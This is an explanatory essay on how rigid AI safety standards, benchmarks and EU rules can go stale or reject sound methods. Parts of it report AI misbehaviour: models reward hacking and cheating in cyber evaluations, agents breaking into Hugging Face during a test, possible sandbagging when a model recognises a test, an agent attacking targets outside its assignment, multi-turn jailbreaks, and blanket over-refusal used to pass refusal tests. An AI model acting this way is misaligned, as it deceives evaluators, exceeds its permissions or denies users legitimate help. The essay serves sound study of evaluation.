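# Rigid AI safety standards and their effect on new research methods

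## What is a safety standard for AI, and when is it rigid?

A safety standard for artificial intelligence (AI) is an agreed or legally backed document that sets out what a developer must do or show before an AI system counts as acceptably safe. Europe has used technical standards for decades to fill in the detail of its product laws, but the first one to carry legal weight under the European Union's AI Act gained that status only in October 2026. AI methods change quickly, so a test that suits one generation of systems may be a poor fit for the next.

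Suppose a hospital wants software that flags the scans a doctor should read first. Its safety test, designed for conventional software, runs the same scan through twice and passes the system only if the two outputs match exactly. A modern AI model can fail this test while doing its job well. Many AI techniques involve chance, so the same model can give different outputs from one run to the next, even with the same inputs and nominally identical settings, as Bisconti and Galisai point out in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026). Say that over ten runs on a thousand scans, the wording of the model's reports varies, but the share of diseased scans it flags stays between 94 and 95 per cent. The model would fail because its wording varies, even though the flagging rate, which a doctor would care about, is stable. (The hospital and its figures are invented; Bisconti and Galisai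 argue the point in general and report no product that failed this way.)

The developer could pass by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the chance process) and freezing the hardware and software versions. The outputs would then match, but often under conditions quite unlike everyday use. Bisconti and Galisai would rather change the test, so that reproducibility means that measured properties stay stable under controlled variation. Drafters can avoid the problem if they anticipate it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that make the most advanced AI models, defines reproducibility as getting consistent evaluation results, which is less strict than requiring identical outputs.

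### The parts of a standard

An evaluation is any procedure that produces evidence about what an AI system can do or tends to do. Running the thousand scans is an evaluation, and so is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Judging the result requires a criterion, which consists of a measure (the share of diseased scans flagged) and a pass mark (at least 93 per cent, say). The results of one evaluation can be judged against several criteria. Bisconti and Galisai note that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They therefore want general AI standards to define families of tests, and separate documents for each sector to set the pass marks.

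A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It becomes part of a safety criterion when somebody sets a pass mark.

A threshold is any value at which a consequence follows. A pass mark is a threshold, but some thresholds only trigger duties. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and therefore requires extra safety work, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The number is a proxy for capability, not a direct measure of danger. In 2025, the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's chapter doubted that this threshold would continue to identify only the most advanced models.

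A standard specifies evaluations and a criterion for judging the results, and a release or sale may depend on that judgment. Here, a standard is rigid when it specifies the accepted evidence and has no workable route for other evidence or for timely revision. A demanding pass mark or a long list of tests does not make a standard rigid if developers can have different evidence considered. But a route that takes so much time and money that nobody uses it leaves the standard about as rigid as if there were no route.

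### Four kinds of rule

Standards differ in what they specify. A prescriptive rule names the technique or test a provider must use. Bisconti and Galisai sketch a rule that would require providers whose systems output probabilities to supply calibration curves, the method of computing them and the bins used. A system is well calibrated if, for example, outcomes it gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. To check this, a tester sorts the cases into groups, called bins. An assessor can quickly check compliance with such a rule, but a system that handles uncertainty in some other way, perhaps by declining to answer, may have no probabilities to plot.

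A performance-based rule specifies the required result and lets developers choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule could require a medical triage tool to maintain a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) across stated rates of disease. A developer could meet this requirement with a neural network or a hand-written list of rules, but could not change the measure itself.

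Management-based rules require a company to run a process, on the theory that a well-run process tends to produce safe products. Under Measure 8.1 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI), a company must assign four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance means that someone, such as the head of internal audit, checks whether the company's risk management is adequate and reports to the board or a similar body. None of this depends on how the model works, so the rules can easily accommodate a new kind of model, but a company can assign all four responsibilities and still release something dangerous.

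A goal-based rule requires a company to argue that it has met the goal. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must explain to EU officials in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The European Commission's chapter gives the company wide freedom in how it structures the argument. Engineers in other fields call this kind of structured argument, together with its supporting evidence, a safety case.

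Real documents mix the four. The same chapter sets a performance-based requirement that companies protect their models against an attacker described as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. It also sets prescriptive requirements by listing particular security measures, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

A standard can be rigid in its measure, its pass mark, the evidence it accepts or the procedure for changing any of these, and the four kinds of rule are prone to rigidity in different parts. The calibration clause fixes both the measure and the evidence, so a system without the required kind of output cannot be scored, however low the pass mark. The triage rule can be rigid in its measure and its pass mark. Sensitivity, for example, cannot be calculated for a tool that speeds up treatment without sorting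 patients into ill and healthy.

Management-based rules can become rigid through their paperwork, because only a large enough company can fill the required posts and committees. The EU code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms, evidently for this reason. Goal-based rules specify the least in writing, and their rigidity tends to come from the assessor's habits. If the officials who read safety arguments only know how to judge benchmark scores, they will reject an argument built on other evidence even though no written rule forbids it. Bisconti and Galisai want a shared template and vocabulary so that assessors can challenge the reasoning properly. That seems sensible, though a template can also become rigid.

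The procedure for change matters to all four, because a poor measure does limited harm if a committee can replace it within months. Some wording also reduces the need for replacement. The EU chapter repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations and defines the phrase as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, so the requirement changes as the field advances. However, this means a company cannot be sure in advance which tests will satisfy the requirement.

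### Who sets the criteria at the end of 2026

No single body sets safety standards for AI. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act of 2024, which treats two groups of products separately. One group, high-risk AI systems, includes those used in recruitment, credit scoring, medical devices and law enforcement. Their providers will have to meet requirements for accuracy, human oversight and other matters, which technical standards are supposed to spell out. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers postponed these duties partly because the standards were late, and the duties will now apply from December 2027 for most uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

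Providers of general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and much else, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them since August 2026. The voluntary code sets out these duties in detail. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign.

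The EU code requires each signatory to have a criterion for risk but lets the company choose it. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, a policy that specifies which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and defines its own risk tiers in it. The tiers must be measurable, refer to what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Even this was an improvement, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, which described recent assessments in which acceptable risk thresholds appeared to be almost universally undefined. It saw value in setting tiers early because a company could not then loosen its tolerance just before a release.

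In the United States, California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most advanced models. National institutes are another source of criteria. Britain's AI Security Institute evaluates models but has no regulation to enforce, so its methods spread only to the extent that developers and governments choose to adopt them.

Reviewers at the large machine-learning conferences decide whether the evidence in a research paper is good enough to publish. They have no legal power, but if regulators define the state of the art by the forefront of research, reviewers' views on which evidence is respectable are likely to become part of what regulators expect.

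Which of these bodies matters most depends on the research, and "AI-based research" covers three kinds: research that builds AI systems, such as work on a new training method; research on the safety of those systems, such as a new technique for detecting deception in a model; and research in another science that uses AI or that AI carries out, as when a biologist has a model propose drug candidates. The biologist may never read an AI safety standard, but it will still affect the biologist's work if a developer meets its duties on biological weapons by making the model refuse most questions about viruses. The EU chapter addresses this problem by encouraging targeted methods that reduce biosecurity risk without unduly weakening useful biomedical capabilities, and it acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort.

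### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

According to the European Ombudsman, since 1985 EU lawmakers have limited product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that the AI Act does the same because its requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately abstract, and companies would find them hard to implement without more prescriptive standards. The presumption of conformity links the standards to the law, so anyone who follows an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty.

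A standard reaches that point in stages, and so far EN 18286 is the only AI standard to have completed them all. It is a management-based standard that covers the quality management system a provider of high-risk AI must run.

The first stage is a request from the European Commission that identifies the legal provisions that need supporting standards and sets target dates. In May 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on AI. The Commission's *General FAQ* now lists ten areas for these standards, including risk management, the quality of datasets, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

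A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend only as observers. The committee uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Annex Z maps each requirement in the standard to a provision of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping.

The draft then goes out for public enquiry, and the national bodies vote on it. EN 18286 went out for consultation on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's commentary *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates its approval to June 2026.

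A standard approved by the standards bodies gains legal effect only when the Commission has reviewed it against the Act, found it satisfactory, and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. For EN 18286, Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the publication date as 14 October 2026, almost three and a half years after the original request. From that date, a provider that implements the standard is presumed to meet Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

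Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so a certificate of good quality management doesn't help a provider show that its system is accurate. Public authorities can still prove that a provider falls short, but the European Commission describes the presumption as shifting the burden of proof onto them.

That shift largely explains why a voluntary standard can become the practical default. A provider is free to use another specification, but Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, explains that it then gets no presumption and must itself demonstrate how the specification connects to the essential requirements of the law. Smith considers the flexibility a significant gain. Still, a company with a launch date will often prefer the route on which the regulator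 carries the burden. Assessors also have reason to prefer that route, because one-off evidence takes longer to judge and is hard to compare across cases.

A standard can put a novel method at a disadvantage without banning it. If the cited test does not fit the method, the developer loses the presumption of conformity for that duty and must prove compliance from scratch, while a competitor with a conventional method can rely on the standard. The more expensive that proof is, the closer the voluntary standard comes to being compulsory.

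The EU's code for general-purpose models puts similar pressure on companies through a weaker legal mechanism. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. CSET wrote in 2025 that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", but the European Commission says only harmonised standards, which are written at its request, provide that benefit. The Commission is the better source on its own rules. As CSET also notes, companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, and the code gives them a good idea of the depth and rigour that officials may expect.

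### Two ways to be wrong

Any pass/fail criterion can lead assessors to reject a method that is safe enough (a false rejection) or accept one that is not (a false acceptance). Assessors cannot directly observe whether a method is safe enough when they make the decision. They have only a test result, and the results for safe and unsafe methods overlap.

The table illustrates the mechanism with invented numbers for 100 methods that are safe enough and 100 that are not, all scored on a test from 0 to 100. Each cell gives three counts: the first with a pass mark of 80, the second with the same test and a pass mark of 70, and the third with a better test and a pass mark of 80.

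| | Safe enough | Not safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | Correct acceptance: 70, then 90, then 90 | False acceptance: 5, then 20, then 3 |
| **Fails** | False rejection: 30, then 10, then 10 | Correct rejection: 95, then 80, then 97 |

On the original test, 20 safe methods and 15 unsafe ones score between 70 and 80. Lowering the pass mark from 80 to 70 admits all 35, because the test does not separate the safe from the unsafe in that range. False rejections fall from 30 to 10, but false acceptances rise from 5 to 20. Raising the mark back to 80 reverses both changes. Only the better test, on which the scores of safe and unsafe methods overlap less, reduces both kinds of error.

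Where to set the pass mark on a test depends on how bad each kind of error would be. The European Commission's chapter leans towards caution. It requires companies to add a safety margin that allows for, among other things, evaluations that failed to draw out everything a model can do and safeguards that someone might get round. Such a margin reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. That trade-off may well be right where the potential harm is a biological weapon. The balance is harder to strike for a tool that sorts hospital scans, because patients also suffer if a good system goes unused.

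The hospital's exact-match test is one of the cases in which the test itself can be improved. Matching outputs are weak evidence of safety, since a system that misses the same tumour every time would pass. Waiving the test for AI would replace one error with the other, because the hospital would then admit erratic models along with steady ones. If the hospital instead measured how much the flagging rate varies from run to run and set a limit on it, it could pass the sound model and reject the erratic one.

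## How do safety evaluation criteria go out of date?

Even if the hospital adopts the better test and limits how much the flagging rate may vary from run to run, that criterion can still go out of date. Developers might train on the thousand scans once the hospital publishes them. A new scanner might produce images unlike any in the set, or the software might start ordering follow-up scans on its own, which a test of flagging rates does not cover. Meeting the same criterion would then be weaker evidence that patients are safe.

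### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. If a test measures how often models comply with harmful requests, and every leading model scores near zero, the models may have improved, or the requests may be too easy to refuse. Saturation is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers use these tests to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, and that argument fails once the model can do everything in the test.

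Tests can become too easy for new AI models, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in May 2026. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, measured by how long each task takes a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the suite, even though AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Without the cap, success rates would have been too high for a reliable estimate. AISI also had harder tests. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be chance.

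Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They collected benchmarks from 61 documents that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added others that researchers often cite. They kept the text-only tests with clear scoring and reasonably current results, then added a few to fill gaps, for a total of 60. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap might vary by chance. They used this ratio, R, to calculate a saturation index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are too close to separate and close to 0 when they are far apart.

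If the best model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 94, the standard error of the gap is about 3.2 points by Akhtar and colleagues' method. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 0.31, and the saturation index is 0.91. If the fifth-best model scored 85 per cent instead, the index would be about 0.003. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high or very high saturation.

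The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues accounted for test size. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 10,000 questions counted as 100. With the full 10,000, the index in the first example would drop from 0.91 to below 0.001. When they reran the analysis with full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated. The index also measures only how tightly the top scores cluster, so five models stuck at 40 per cent could produce a high value too.

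Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5 per cent were saturated, compared with 42.9 per cent of those under two. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, too few to conclude much. The sample covers areas such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks, with no separate category for safety. The findings probably apply best to tests of dangerous capabilities, which also measure ability.

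### Why METR's scale stops at 16 hours

METR, a non-profit research group, measures ability on a scale with no maximum score, but its measurements have hit a ceiling too. METR first establishes how long skilled people take to complete each task in a set, many of them in software engineering. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, meaning it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

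To locate that crossing point, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. If the model also completes most of the longest tasks, the crossing point lies near or beyond the longest task length tested. Its estimated position then depends on a handful of tasks and the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. The estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

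If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, nobody could say with confidence whether it applied to Mythos Preview. To find out, METR would need many more long tasks, and timing one person on a single 40-hour task takes a full working week.

### Leakage of test items

Developers train models on text from much of the public internet, which may include a benchmark's questions or answers. A model trained on these tends to do better on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind. On a safety benchmark, it may learn to refuse the exact prompts while still answering close variants.

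For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One argued that a test prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, because models soon stop failing on that particular example. He estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark rather than a safety test, partly because of leakage. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit in which OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory as well as skill.

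Models that can search the web may also find answers during the test. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after an improved detection system found three more solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. The best score for a single agent fell from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. Leakage can have little effect on a score, so evaluators need to estimate that effect before they discard a test.

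### Drift in what counts as harm

Even a secret test can go out of date if the harms it covers change. One developer interviewed by Li and colleagues mentioned a recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A test of health misinformation written before those drugs became popular would probably contain no questions about them. The meaning of a harm can shift too. Li and colleagues cite research on hate speech, whose targets and vocabulary change over time while a fixed dataset keeps its old examples and labels. These changes are hard to spot from scores alone, because a model's score on the old test can stay steady while users run into new problems.

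*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 benchmarks and suggests that most are poorly placed to pick up such changes. Of these, 170 (81 per cent) fixed both the risks and the prompts in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of risks that researchers had already anticipated, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. The review classifies benchmarks by content and does not follow them over time, so it shows how exposed they are to drift but not how many it has affected.

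Yu and colleagues also found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, which ignore how often each kind of request occurs in real use. They propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of self-harm prompts and 80.6 per cent of prompts about violence and extremism. The first kind made up about 0.05 per cent of real use and the second 0.79 per cent. Their formula gives roughly one unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries and 150 unrefused requests about violence and extremism. (The paper prints a figure more than seven times as high for violence and extremism, which does not follow from its own formula.)

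The calculation also shows how a model can keep meeting a pass mark while changes in what users ask make harmful answers more common. If requests about violent extremism became ten times as common, the expected number of harmful answers would rise tenfold, but the refusal rate would not change. The method assumes that benchmark prompts are about as hard to refuse as real ones, which may be wrong.

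### Optimising for the measure

According to Goodhart's law, a measure loses its value once people aim for it. A developer can easily raise a model's refusal rate, for example, by making it refuse more of everything. Anthropic discussed this problem in a research post on safety evaluations, published on 13 November 2026. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company pointed out that a model could score well on a test of refusal rates by refusing every question about suicide, leaving a person in crisis without support. The company recommends measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests alongside how often it complies with harmful ones. A developer would then have to improve the model's judgment to do well on both.

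Automated grading can also be exploited. Many evaluators use one AI model to grade another's answers. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that these graders may score longer answers higher, or rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it includes a disclaimer. A developer who trains a model to score well with such a grader could end up with longer answers and more disclaimers, but the same harmful content.

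A model can also exploit a test without the developer intending it. In reward hacking, as this is usually called, a model finds a shortcut to a passing score instead of doing what the test was meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. That month, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded in an August report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

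Models may behave differently if they recognise a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's 2026 risk report, which raises the possibility that models recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. A model that recognises a test could "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, for example to look less dangerous. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an AI agent in a sealed-off test environment identified the institute by name, despite the researchers' initial countermeasures. Older models were presumably worse at recognising tests, so a test that worked on them may be less informative about newer ones. How much less is unclear, since Anthropic admits that its methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect.

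### From single answers to conversations and agents

Many safety tests send a model one prompt and grade one answer, but people who want harmful information often ask for it gradually. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's November post in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless by itself, but the whole conversation reveals the plan.

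A model that meets a pass mark for single answers may still fail often in long conversations. If a model gives an acceptable answer 98 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get through a 20-answer conversation without a failure only about 67 per cent of the time (0.98^20). Real attackers adapt to each reply, so the true figure could be much lower.

Anthropic recommends grading the whole conversation and failing the model if it responds inappropriately at any point. A second AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, which is more realistic than a fixed script. But each run produces a different conversation, so evaluators have to compare failure rates over many runs.

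Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attacks on Anthropic's Claude models succeeded only a few per cent of the time with single prompts and 11 to 16 per cent of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly on single prompts, but in conversations attacks succeeded against it least often, about 8 per cent of the time. In Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the two success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, and another set of attacks might rank the models differently. Still, a buyer who relied on single-prompt results could have chosen a model that is more vulnerable in conversations.

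AI agents, which use tools and take actions, can cause harm without receiving a harmful request. In September 2026, AISI published simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Such attacks work through software the victims rely on. Nobody had asked the model for these attacks, so a test of whether it refuses harmful requests would have missed the behaviour.

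Testing agents can itself be dangerous. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access. That was probably sensible, but it leaves evaluators with less evidence about how agents behave online, where many will be used.

AISI has begun to address these gaps with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, which sets out the problems facing the most advanced developers and the technical practices they most urgently need. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. AISI says it will develop the practices with industry and others, so the document is closer to a work plan than a finished set of criteria.

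### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations can serve as a proxy for risk because models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.

Engineers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need 1.08 × 10^25, just above it. There is no reason to think that the risk jumps between those two sizes, but a simple rule needs a cutoff.

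More efficient training weakens the link between computation and capability. Suppose a model needs 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train this year, and a better method halves that next year. A developer could then train an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations and avoid the EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk, which applies above 10^25 operations, though the model would be just as dangerous. The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it with models well behind the most advanced ones, and they will face extra duties meant for the leading developers.

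A model's capability can also depend on how much computation it uses after training. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before they answer, and agents can make repeated attempts. AISI found in 2026 that agents' measured capability changed when it raised the limit on computation during a test. But the number of training operations is the same whether a user lets the model use 2 million tokens on a task or 20 million. The Act counts fine-tuning and other work to improve a model before release, but not the computation when people use it later.

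The Act has ways to correct the proxy. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology advances. The threshold is therefore less rigid than it looks, provided officials have good evidence about what models can do.

### Why outdated tests stay in use

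Benchmark developers know about most of these problems, but four of the five whom Li and colleagues interviewed had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. One had intended to maintain his, but lost the incentive because he heard so little about whether anyone used it. Another needed new data on mental health, which was hard to get. The fifth, the developer who sets expiry dates, updates his benchmark regularly, so Li and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write in their discussion that their participants do not maintain their benchmarks.

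The developers also did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those working in industry relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, which they could update as products and users changed. Companies rarely share these internal tests. If this pattern is common, outsiders cannot inspect the most up-to-date tests, and a standards body looking for a public test to cite will find mostly older ones. Li and colleagues also note that the field has no agreed way to retire a benchmark, whereas software developers routinely publish notices that a version is out of date.

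Five interviews can show that these reasons exist but give little evidence of how common they are. The researchers recruited the interviewees through professional contacts and social media, so they were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, four out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 28 to more than 99 per cent of all developers.

### Obsolete, or never valid?

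Some criteria that look out of date were poor measures from the start. They had low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. One way to tell whether a criterion is outdated or was always flawed is to check whether it worked on the systems it was written for. New questions or harder tasks may restore a criterion that once worked, but new questions of the same type will reproduce the fault in one that never did.

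METR's time horizon is outdated only for the most capable models, since it still works for models that fail many of the longer tasks. A refusal rate alone was never a valid measure of safety, because a model that refused everything would always have scored perfectly. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) already warned that many evaluation suites were limited as indicators of capability or safety.

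Google DeepMind's only test of whether a model could do AI research is another example. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the company first gave the model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and the result was about 0.72. The model had not improved, but a single attempt had been a poor measure of what users could get from it, since they can often try again and keep the best result.

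Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that automatically graded questions with fixed answers made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Such questions make models easy to compare, but building a weapon also takes laboratory work. If good answers do not predict success in a laboratory, replacing the questions every year will not make the evaluations a better measure of risk.

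Age explains only some of the gaps in single-prompt tests. These tests were incomplete even when the first popular chatbots came out, because people could already hold long conversations with them. But the tests don't cover agents' actions largely because they were designed before agents were widely used.

SWE-bench Verified had both problems. Leaked questions made it less useful over time, and OpenAI's audit found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks it examined had faulty checks, which had rejected correct solutions since the benchmark's release. OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so the share across the whole benchmark may well be lower.

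## How can a fixed criterion reject a sound new method?

Mistakes in some of SWE-bench Verified's checks caused them to reject correct solutions. A criterion can also reject a sound method when it contains no mistakes and the assessor applies it exactly. This mostly happens to novel methods, meaning ways of building, safeguarding, testing or using AI that nobody had in mind when writing the existing criteria.

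One route to a false rejection is a test that measures a technique instead of a result. The hospital's exact-match test had this fault.

Sometimes no accepted test exists for a new method. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a model's written reasoning on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the steps that lead to the answer). A model that reasons without writing anything down has no text to score. An assessor would have to give it zero or leave the entry blank, and either would probably count as a failure, even if the model behaves safely.

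Developers of a new method may also have to produce evidence that was never required for older methods. Under the European Commission's chapter for advanced models, a company can skip part of the work, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the chapter's full risk assessment, provided the company knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

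To qualify for the lighter treatment, a new model must score no higher than the reference on tests of capability and risk, apart from minor differences. Its developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no difference that could materially raise the risk. A lightly retrained copy of an older model can meet these conditions fairly easily, but a model with a new design might get the same scores and still fail them, because nobody can yet rule out that the design brings new risks. Its developer then has to do the full assessment, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the evaluations involved. Some extra scrutiny is reasonable because years of use without a disaster count as evidence of safety, though the older model may have been released before anyone examined such models closely.

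Finally, a blunt safeguard blocks legitimate research along with misuse. A model that refuses most questions about viruses may pass a biosecurity test, but it also refuses biologists who ask those questions for legitimate research.

### When a test counts refusals

For years, developers trained chatbots to either answer a request or refuse it. The natural test for such a model is to send it harmful requests and count the refusals. But many risky questions have a part that a model can safely answer. Somebody who asks how car thieves work may be writing a novel or fitting an alarm, and a general description of well-known methods helps a thief very little.

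In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to train models to answer the safe part of a request. They first show what goes wrong with refusal training. They sent the o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained with the new method, withheld the details even when the request was neutral. It referred the user to fireworks safety codes and offered other help, such as a list of questions for a supplier.

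The new method changes the reward used in training. One grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety, another scores it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. With invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer might get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might get 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer without the dangerous details might get 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative gets a higher reward than a bare "no".

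A test that counts refusals can fail a model that answers risky questions safely. Suppose the test asks 100 risky questions and requires 95 refusals to pass. A model that refuses every question would pass, but one that refuses 60 and gives overviews for the other 40 would fail, even though none of its answers would help anyone do harm.

Yuan and colleagues judged the models' answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. The version trained with safe completions was safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. The safety gap was wider between the released models. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use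 prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also a better model in other ways, so the comparison between the two smaller versions is better evidence about the method.

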